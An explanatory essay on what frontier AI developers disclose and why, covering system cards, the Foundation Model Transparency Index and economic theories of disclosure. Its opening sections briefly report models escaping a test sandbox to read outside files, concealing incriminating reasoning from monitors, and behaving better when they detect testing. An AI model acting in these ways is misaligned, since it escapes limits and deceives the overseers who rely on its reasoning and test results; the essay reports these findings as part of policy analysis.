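# What makes AI companies disclose more or less: regulation, competition, reputation, litigation and voluntary commitments

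## What do AI developers disclose, to whom, and what pushes them?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, including what data they were trained on, how they behaved in tests and what went wrong before release. Disclosure means giving any of this information to someone outside the company, whether the public, a regulator, an auditor, a court or investors. The law requires some disclosure, and the rest is voluntary.

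OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a fairly typical case. OpenAI published the model with a long system card, a document describing its tests, limits and safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The card also reports how well Astra resists prompt injection, an attack that plants malicious instructions in material the model reads. Its success rate at resisting these attacks on one internal test was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Some findings are unflattering. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and less likely to put incriminating information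 there, which makes it harder for OpenAI to monitor. OpenAI also discloses this in its *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter version for people who won't read the card.

The section on data and training is three paragraphs long. In it, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the model to reason. OpenAI doesn't name any source of data there, or say how large the model is or how much computing power it used to train it. It had disclosed slightly more nine months earlier in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which named three kinds of source: public internet material, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

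Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 two days before Astra. They are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long but describes the make-up of the training data in one sentence, as "a proprietary mix" of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic does add some practical details, such as the name of its web crawler and the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. For the previous version, *Behold Mythos!* (2026), by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he found no meaningful differences in the next version's training summary. Both companies publish a lot about how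 their models behave but very little about how they made them.

### The kinds of disclosure

A system card describes one release. The developer usually also has a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework sets capability thresholds in advance, and the developer reports in the system card which ones a model has crossed. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes a model that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. A reader needs the framework to know what follows from that judgment. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance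 Framework, which sets out how it meets its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice.

A risk report covers a company's overall position at a given date, and later system cards can refer back to it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", having earlier rated it "very low". It cited its August 2026 risk report for the explanation, which was that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. The public version of that report has redactions.

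An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Less serious incidents tend to appear in other documents. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic described the event in the system card and rated its severity as low. The company chose that rating itself, which matters a lot where a duty to report depends on severity. Companies also publish accounts of what their customers tried to do. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September report by Anthropic on misuse it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

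The last two kinds of disclosure are training-data summaries and financial filings. A training-data summary describes where a developer got a model's training data, the subject that the September cards cover least. A company submits financial filings to a securities regulator so that investors can judge the business. For a company about to sell shares to the US public for the first time, the main filing is the S-1 registration document. Because a filing describes the company rather than the model, it can include information that no system card would, such as losses, pending lawsuits or dependence on a few suppliers.

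### Who receives it

The public can read system cards, safety frameworks and the parts of a risk report that the company has not blacked out. A regulator may receive more in confidence. An outside evaluator gets access to the model, often before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. A court can order a company to hand documents to its opponent during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must produce relevant material. Much of it goes no further than the opposing lawyers. Investors get filings, which the public can usually read too.

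These groups want different things. Investors, as Allison-Hope and Wallace point out, need to know about risks to a company's financial position, governments about effects on society and the economy, civil society organisations about effects on people, and AI researchers about safety and security. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer and mean little to an investor. Formal reporting standards handle this through the idea of material information: a fact is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users. By that standard nobody can call a disclosure sufficient without first saying for whom. (Allison-Hope and Wallace do have a stake in formal reporting. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit with its own draft recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope counts it as a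 client. But the point about audiences doesn't depend on accepting those recommendations.)

Keeping the audiences separate also prevents mistakes about what a rule has achieved. Suppose a law requires developers to report every serious incident to a state office, which must keep the reports confidential. A company that used to report nothing now files ten reports a year, but a researcher who scores companies on their public documents would record no effect. The public can't read the reports, though it may still benefit because the office can now investigate or warn people. Conversely, a company can publish a 200-page document that contains nothing new to its regulator.

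Information disclosed to one audience sometimes reaches another, often through an outside evaluator. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz relayed the estimate in a review of the Fable 5.2 card, while objecting to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy. An outsider could support that objection with a number because METR had published its estimate. If METR had reported only to Anthropic, the company would have disclosed just as much to its evaluator, but readers would have had only Anthropic's judgment.

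### Quantity, accuracy and checkability

People who call a company "transparent" may mean that it discloses a lot, that its disclosures are true, or that others can verify them. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The quantity of disclosure is the easiest aspect to measure because a scorer can count the questions a company answers, and it is most of what transparency scores capture. Page counts are a poor substitute because the amount disclosed can vary widely by topic. Anthropic's card, for example, devotes dozens of pages to capabilities and one sentence to the composition of the training data.

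The number of questions a card answers does not show whether the answers are correct. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The revision corrected some of the card's answers without changing how many questions it answered. OpenAI had already revised the alignment section on 9 September to clarify how the tests related to the model's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Outsiders know about these changes because OpenAI keeps a public change log. If a company replaced the figures without disclosing the change, its reporting would look more accurate than it had been.

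A developer can also honestly publish an accurate test score that gives a false picture of its model. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. OpenAI concedes that this limits what its alignment results can show. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company then reported even more signs of this awareness in Astra's November successor.

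Disclosed results also differ in whether outsiders can check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for a coding model from February, includes some results that are easier to check than others. OpenAI tested the model on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and reported a score of 90%. It disclosed that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges, so an outsider with access to the model could attempt the same test and allow for the omission. OpenAI also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the hard-to-find practical knowledge involved in creating a biological threat. It wrote those questions with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has not published them, so outsiders can read the result but can do little to check it.

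There is a decent reason to keep test questions secret, because public questions can end up in training data and a model may then score well from memory. Secrecy protects the accuracy of the result but also makes it harder to check, so people who want "more transparency" may have to choose between accuracy and the ability to check it. An outside evaluator can partly solve this by running or inspecting a private test without releasing it. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and engaged external evaluators for others. How much the evaluators' work reassures the public depends on how much access they had and whether they were free to publish unwelcome findings.

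Policy proposals reflect the same distinction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a request by the state's governor, argued for a "trust but verify" approach. It recommended requiring companies to publish information, along with third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. Publication requirements mostly increase the quantity of disclosure, while evaluators and employees who can speak safely can say when a published claim is false.

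### The pressures

Six pressures bear on what a developer discloses, and most of them can push either way.

- Regulation can compel a company to publish or report, though it may also lead the company to stop at the legal minimum.
- Competition gives a company reason to hide what rivals could copy and to publish what will win customers.
- Reputation rewards a company for looking open, and can punish it for the bad news that openness brings out.
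- Lawsuits and investigations can force documents out of a company, while the fear of them teaches its staff to write less down.
- Voluntary commitments give outsiders a promise to hold a company to, although the company chooses the wording and can usually change it.
- Selling shares to the public obliges a company to describe its business and risks to investors, and makes it more careful about everything else it says.

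Competition can lead a developer to disclose more about some things and less about others within the same release. Anthropic's September card reports results on many capability tests and notes where the model set new records, which is useful to researchers and also good advertising. Developers also protect material that would help a rival catch up. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes how the company keeps its models' exact reasoning traces from people who would use them to copy the models' abilities. OpenAI presents this as a matter of safety and national security, and it may well be, but a company with purely commercial motives would do the same. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed just from the fact that the traces are hidden.

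Several pressures usually act at once, so a change in disclosure seldom has one clear cause. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released outside the company to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging". Several things could explain the admission. OpenAI's own framework calls for the assessment. California's transparency law, SB 53, had been in force since January. Outside testers might have contradicted a denial. Some customers will also see a high capability rating as a point in the model's favor.

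Timing alone can't show why a company discloses more or less. OpenAI's description of its training data got shorter between December 2025 and September 2026, and SB 53 came into force in between. It is hard to believe that a transparency law made the company less transparent about its data. Concern about copyright suits or rivals, or a routine edit, would explain the shorter wording at least as well, and OpenAI's description doesn't include a reason for the change.

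Better evidence comes from comparing companies that a rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, or from internal documents that show why managers made a decision. Sometimes a company states its reason. Anthropic writes that it engages external evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to meet legal obligations. This is stronger evidence that the law led to the testing than a coincidence of dates would be, but Anthropic might have hired the same evaluators without any law.

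## Are AI developers disclosing more or less than before?

The best-known measure of disclosure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that people build products on. For the index, a university-led team scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025.

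The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a paper from November 2026, still relies on it. The paper treats the 17-point fall as a sign that companies have not improved over time. However, the fall doesn't reliably measure how much companies changed, because the team scored a different set of companies in 2025 and rewrote most of the questions. Some large developers did disclose less, and research from 2026 also suggests a decline in disclosure.

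### How the index works

Each of the 100 questions, called indicators, is worth one point or zero. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into building a model, such as data and computing power ("upstream"); 30 covered the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 covered its distribution and use ("downstream").

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model that addressed every indicator, and seven agreed. The team chose six more companies for their importance, including Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and compiled those reports itself from public documents. It also had an AI agent search the same sources. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed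 information that they had found on an average of eight.

Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Every company could then contest its draft scores, often through long email exchanges and video calls. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends quite heavily on how much effort it puts into the process.

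The indicator on computing hardware shows how scoring works. A company earns the point by disclosing both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build the model. In 2024, Meta met this definition for Llama 2 by reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025, it reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for Llama 4 (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Wan and colleagues list this as a partial regression because it gives the type of chip but not the number. The 2025 answer isn't obviously worse, though, because readers can use GPU-hours to estimate roughly how much computation the training took. To do that from a chip count, they would also need to know how long the chips ran.

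| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies; the team for the other 6 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

### Why scores rose in 2024

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The main change was in who supplied the evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had already published. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on themselves, and 14 did. The companies could include unpublished information, which the researchers then made public. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points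 to the average score.

New information therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could have other causes, such as public documents that the 2023 search missed, a change in which companies were sampled, or newer models with better documentation.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. The questions were also the same, but this time the company answered them, and it published its first model card for Jurassic-2 in the process. Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. OpenAI disclosed new information on only one indicator, about detecting machine-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

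Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Scores on data labour (the people companies pay to write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they hadn't used outside workers. The score among the other companies was 36%.

The public learned a lot in 2024, mostly because researchers asked companies for information and published the answers. This doesn't show that companies were becoming more open on their own. In the same paper, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency in the field had been declining for several years and was unlikely to recover soon.

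### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

Companies were less willing to take part in Stanford's transparency index in 2025, which is a small piece of evidence that they had become less forthcoming. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the team it was too busy.

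The fall in the average is harder to interpret. The published scores allow a rough division of the 17 points:

- About 8.5 points came from adding four low-scoring newcomers: xAI, DeepSeek, the Chinese company Alibaba and the image-generation company Midjourney. They averaged 21.5.
- About 2.6 points came from losing five developers whose average score in 2024 had been higher than that of the nine that stayed.
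- About 6.1 points came from lower scores at the nine companies that the team assessed in both years.

Nearly two thirds of the fall reflects changes in which companies were in the sample. The remaining 6.1 points come mostly from two companies. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. The other seven averaged slightly more than in 2024, because large gains at IBM (64 to 95) and Writer (56 to 72) outweighed declines at the other five.

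The indicators had changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. It deliberately made several of them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of training. A few indicators became easier. Companies now had to name only their five largest sources of data, for instance, rather than all of them. But a company could still lose points while publishing exactly what it had published a year earlier. Amazon's drop of two points and Anthropic's drop of five are therefore weak evidence that either company disclosed less, especially as Anthropic had written its own report in 2024 and didn't in 2025.

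Mistral's fall is too big to dismiss in this way, but two changes complicate the comparison. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, whereas the team had to compile one in 2025, so anything the company hadn't published no longer counted. The team also scored a different kind of model. In 2024 it scored Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in 2025 it scored Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero.

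Meta is easier to compare over time because it wrote its own report and had an open-weight flagship model both times. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful output it wanted Llama 2 to avoid, but it made no similar disclosure for Llama 4.

Other companies also stopped answering questions they had once answered. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but gave no figure for its newer model. Changes in the questions can't explain losses like these. However, Wan and colleagues offer them only as examples and don't count how common they were.

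Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six companies' scores fell between 2024 and 2025, but as a group they still scored higher than in 2023. That comparison somewhat favors the 2025 scores, because five of the six wrote their own reports that year and none did in 2023. Meta and OpenAI went from the top of the group to the bottom, despite having the chance to report new information in 2025, so their disclosure most plausibly did decline. The evidence on Google, Amazon and Anthropic is too weak to support much of a conclusion either way.

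### Evidence from 2026

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 of the indicators from 2025 to 41 releases from 17 families of models. All 24 indicators are about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In ten families, releases could be compared with the one before, which gave 24 comparisons. Scores fell in 11 of them, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over six releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

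A developer's total score can stay the same while what it discloses changes. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two models with unusually full documentation, both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained three indicators, including the type of hardware, and lost three others, including the amount of computation in the final training run.

The study covers only models that outsiders can download, which excludes Claude and OpenAI's main products. The sample may also make the trend look better than it was. Models normally needed a technical report to qualify, so a developer that stopped writing reports would drop out of the comparison instead of scoring lower. The Llama sequence, for example, ends at Llama 3.1, before the release that came without a report. Islam and Zaman also counted whatever documents were available in 2026, which biases the comparison in the other direction because older models had had longer to accumulate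 them. On balance, the study is decent evidence that disclosure about pretraining doesn't reliably improve from one release to the next, and more often gets worse.

The clearest recent evidence on the leading models concerns computing power. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charted the most capable models over time and found that companies had not reported how much computation they used to train any of them. Outside researchers had been unable to make even a rough estimate for almost all of the models from the past year. Where estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent" so that people could see where the technology was.

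### What companies disclose least

In 2025 companies earned 27% of the available points on upstream indicators, compared with 46% on the model itself and 49% on distribution and use. They scored lowest, at 15%, on the properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points on that topic, and fear of copyright suits gives them a reason not to disclose. Companies scored 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on the model's impact on the world. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model, which readers would need to know to trust the results.

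Companies were much more open about what customers and lawyers want in writing anyway. All 13 companies published terms of use and a log of model changes. Topics such as acceptable use and the release process scored about 70%.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the index's points on risks and 80% on safeguards in the model, but at most three of the 34 upstream points. Their system cards showed the same imbalance in September 2026. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as many points as disclosing a risk evaluation. A reader who mostly cares about dangerous capabilities would probably rank these two companies higher than the index does.

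### Do companies choose to be opaque, or do incentives make them?

Scores varied widely in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM earned all 34 upstream points and Midjourney none. Wan and colleagues infer that a company's own priorities matter more than incentives across the industry. Neither the market nor the law prevents openness, since IBM disclosed nearly everything, or compels it, since xAI disclosed very little.

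Changes over time are stronger evidence for this than the spread is. Meta and IBM were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later. Their scores moved in opposite directions, which a pressure that affected both companies equally couldn't have caused.

Companies don't all face the same pressures, however. The four that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer-focused companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, but that doesn't fully explain their higher scores, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged 36.

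Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so wants to know about its data and safety tests. Some direct support comes from the 2024 edition, when several developers told the researchers that they had taken part because customers were asking about transparency. If that is right, IBM's apparent choice is partly a response to its customers.

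Amazon fits the pattern less well. It sells mainly to businesses but scored 39, about the same as Google. One possible reason is that secrecy is worth more to companies competing to build the most powerful models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company probably gives away less by describing how it made a model that cheap. In general, developers disclosed least about computation for the models that outside estimates suggest took the most computation to train.

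The largest developers also have similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. The index team knows of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. It suggests instead that these companies share a reason to avoid the bottom of the ranking and have little reason to reach the top. That explanation is based on incentives, so it fits poorly with the claim that priorities matter more.

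*ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of what model cards disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-generating models, found that disclosure varied widely between model families and much less within them. One would expect this pattern if developers have settled habits, but it doesn't show whether those habits come from their values or their circumstances.

The inference seems right for the industry as a whole, where some companies try much harder than others. It is less convincing for frontier developers other than xAI, because their scores are so similar and they tend to withhold the same information.

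### What the scores don't measure

A company earns points for disclosing enough, whether or not what it discloses is correct. OpenAI's correction of its HealthBench results in September 2026, for example, would not have changed its score. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what companies disclose after release, cautions that a low score on its scorecard shows that outsiders couldn't verify a disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

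Since 2025, a company can earn a point without disclosing the information itself if it explains that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. The company Writer got full marks on usage data in an edition where no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The rule is fair to companies whose customers run the model themselves, but it probably widens the gap between business-focused developers and the rest.

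Companies can also learn to answer the questions well. For the 2025 edition the team gave them sample answers, and almost every IBM answer copied the format of the samples. IBM did disclose things that nobody else did, including the sources of its licensed data, so its score isn't just good form-filling. (The Stanford centre has a partnership with IBM, and one with Google. The team disclosed both and reported that they hadn't affected the scores.)

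The index largely ignores delays in publication. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers objected, but on most indicators a late document earns the same point as a prompt one. Only the indicators on capability and risk tests require a company to publish its results when it releases the model. The index also can't yet show whether California's SB 53 changed anything, because the 2025 edition covered companies' flagship models as of that May, well before the law took effect.

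The index counts only public disclosure. Some developers told the team in 2024 that they share much more with their customers than with the public, and regulators may also know things the public doesn't. Ritchie argues that the leading companies could immediately publish how much computation they use for training, because they already have to calculate it for reports to regulators.

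## When does a company gain by disclosing what it could keep secret?

In 2025, IBM disclosed nearly everything and xAI very little, though they faced much the same law. Economists have a theory, called unraveling, that all but the worst companies will choose to disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news. Real companies keep far more secret than this predicts, and later theorists have tried to explain why.

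### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. The buyer can count them after the sale, so the seller can't get away with lying. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more, and a seller who promises nothing probably has an empty box.

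The same reasoning applies to a market with many companies. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect.

1. If every company is silent, buyers can't tell them apart and pay the average, $50.
2. Companies above 50 can get more than that by disclosing, so they do.
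3. The silent companies now range from 0 to 50 and are worth $25 on average, so those above 25 disclose as well.
4. The price of silence drops to $12.50, then to $6.25, and so on until almost every company has disclosed.

This process stops only at zero. If every company below some threshold T stays silent, buyers pay them T/2, so a company just under T could nearly double its price by disclosing. Buyers and sellers can work this out in advance, so the rounds needn't actually take place.

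Grossman shows that even a monopolist would disclose everything to customers who buy from it only once, because they would assume the worst about whatever it left out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches essentially the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that any withheld fact is unfavorable.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and the audience can check what companies claim, notices when a company is silent, and acts on what it infers.

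### When disclosure is costly

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia partly explained why companies withhold information by taking the cost of disclosure into account. A company may have to pay to produce and verify the information, or it may lose out when rivals can use it, which is called a proprietary cost. In *Essays on Disclosure*, his 2001 survey of the field, Verrecchia calls proprietary costs arguably the most compelling kind.

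Let c be the cost of disclosing. A company at the threshold T keeps T − c if it discloses and gets T/2 if it doesn't. It is indifferent when these are equal, so T = 2c. If disclosing costs $10, companies below $20 stay silent and buyers pay them $10 each. A company at $25 does better by disclosing, since it keeps $15. A company at $15 would keep only $5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and gets $10.

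Each extra dollar of disclosure cost keeps another 2% of companies from disclosing, and at $50 none do. Buyers are still right on average, because the silent companies really are worth $10 on average. But they can't tell a company worth $2 from one worth $18, so they overpay for the first and underpay for the second.

Disclosure also leaves the companies worse off overall. The 80% that disclose have an average quality of 60 and keep an average of $50, while the rest get an average of $10, so the overall average is $42. If nobody could disclose, it would be $50. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Without such a commitment, the better companies will keep disclosing.

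### When buyers don't know whether a company has tested

Proprietary costs can't explain why a company would hide information that rivals couldn't use. One explanation, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that buyers may not know whether the company has the information.

Suppose that disclosure is free again, but only 75 of 100 companies have tested their products. The other 25 have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Tested companies with scores below about 33 will now stay silent:

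- The 25 untested companies are worth $50 each on average.
- A third of the 75 tested companies, also 25, score below 33.3. They are worth about $16.70 each on average.
- Buyers can't distinguish the two groups, so they pay all 50 silent companies the overall average, $33.30.

A company that hides its score gets $33.30 for its product, the same price as a company that was never tested. A company that scored 20 gains $13.30 by hiding, because its product is worth only $20, while one that scored 40 would lose $6.70. The gain comes at the expense of the untested companies, whose products are worth $50 on average.

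The same calculation for other shares of tested companies shows how little doubt it takes:

| Companies that have tested | Tested companies stay silent below | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

In the last row, nine companies with bad test results can stay silent and be mistaken for the one company that has not tested. Tests that are sometimes inconclusive have a similar effect. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows that a product is bad stays silent and passes for one whose test was inconclusive.

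Smith suggests using the cost model when a company clearly has the information, as when it blacks out parts of a contract it has to file with a regulator. Dye's model fits cases like drug trials better, because investors often don't know whether the company has results yet.

### Do people actually treat silence as bad news?

Restaurants in Los Angeles County provide a fairly good test. In January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, county inspectors began giving each restaurant they visited a card with its hygiene grade. An A meant a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Restaurants had to display the card in cities that had adopted the county's rule, and could choose whether to display it elsewhere. Some cities adopted the rule later than others, seemingly more because of bureaucratic delay than pressure from restaurants, so restaurants that had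 to display the card and those that had a choice are reasonably comparable.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Hygiene grade cards raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.40 points where display was mandatory and 3.25 points, about three quarters as much, where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated the scores.

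Jin and Leslie don't consider this strong evidence for or against unraveling, although it appears to support it. Restaurants in the voluntary cities could see that a requirement was probably coming, and may have cleaned up early. The scores also measure how clean the kitchens were, not how many owners displayed a bad grade. And inspectors may have become more lenient once grades affected restaurants' income, a possibility Jin and Leslie tried to rule out with data on hospital admissions.

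The effects on revenue are more revealing. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Mandatory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by 1% at those with a C. Under voluntary display, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and the effects on B and C restaurants weren't statistically distinguishable from that gain. If customers had treated a missing card as a sign of a bad grade, the B and C restaurants should have fallen clearly behind. The estimates may be too imprecise to show it, but customers also had an innocent explanation for a missing card, at least early on, because, as in Dye's model, they couldn't be sure there was anything to disclose. The inspector might not have come yet.

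Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory more directly in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious.

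A minority of trusting buyers is enough to stop the unraveling. In the earlier market, where disclosure is free and every company has tested, a quarter of buyers might value any silent company at $50 while the rest reason correctly. If the price reflects the average opinion, companies below 20 will stay silent, just as they would if disclosure cost $10 and all buyers were perfectly rational.

The laboratory result is more relevant than the other to products that few people understand, because it isolates how people interpret silence. But it comes from a simple game, and professional buyers might interpret silence better. Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is getting feedback. A diner who gets sick learns something about the restaurant, but someone who uses a product with an undisclosed flaw may never find out about it.

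### Which assumptions hold for AI developers?

None of these economists were writing about AI, so what follows applies their theory to a market they didn't study.

Outsiders can check a score on a public benchmark much more easily than one on a private test, and many of the most important claims are too vague to check at all. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is easy to say and nearly impossible to verify. "Our model is safe" has the same problem. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers for specific failures, such as leaked data. This would work much less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could be more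 than the company is worth.

Whether anyone notices a company's silence depends on the subject. Every developer knows roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, so a company that doesn't publish the figure can't pretend not to have it. Yet Ritchie found that none of the developers of the most capable models has published it. The cost model allows for this if the cost of disclosing is high compared with what the company would gain. The same could happen if the audience doesn't much care about the figure. Either way, when every company is silent, outsiders can learn almost nothing about any one of them from its silence.

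Dye's model fits safety tests better because the public often cannot tell whether a developer ran a particular test or got a clear result. A missing result could mean that the AI model did badly, that the test was inconclusive, or that nobody thought to run it.

Readers also have limited time. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can absorb only a few facts about a product, the seller reports the most favorable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A developer with hundreds of test results can easily select results this way, and few readers of a 200-page system card could list what it leaves out.

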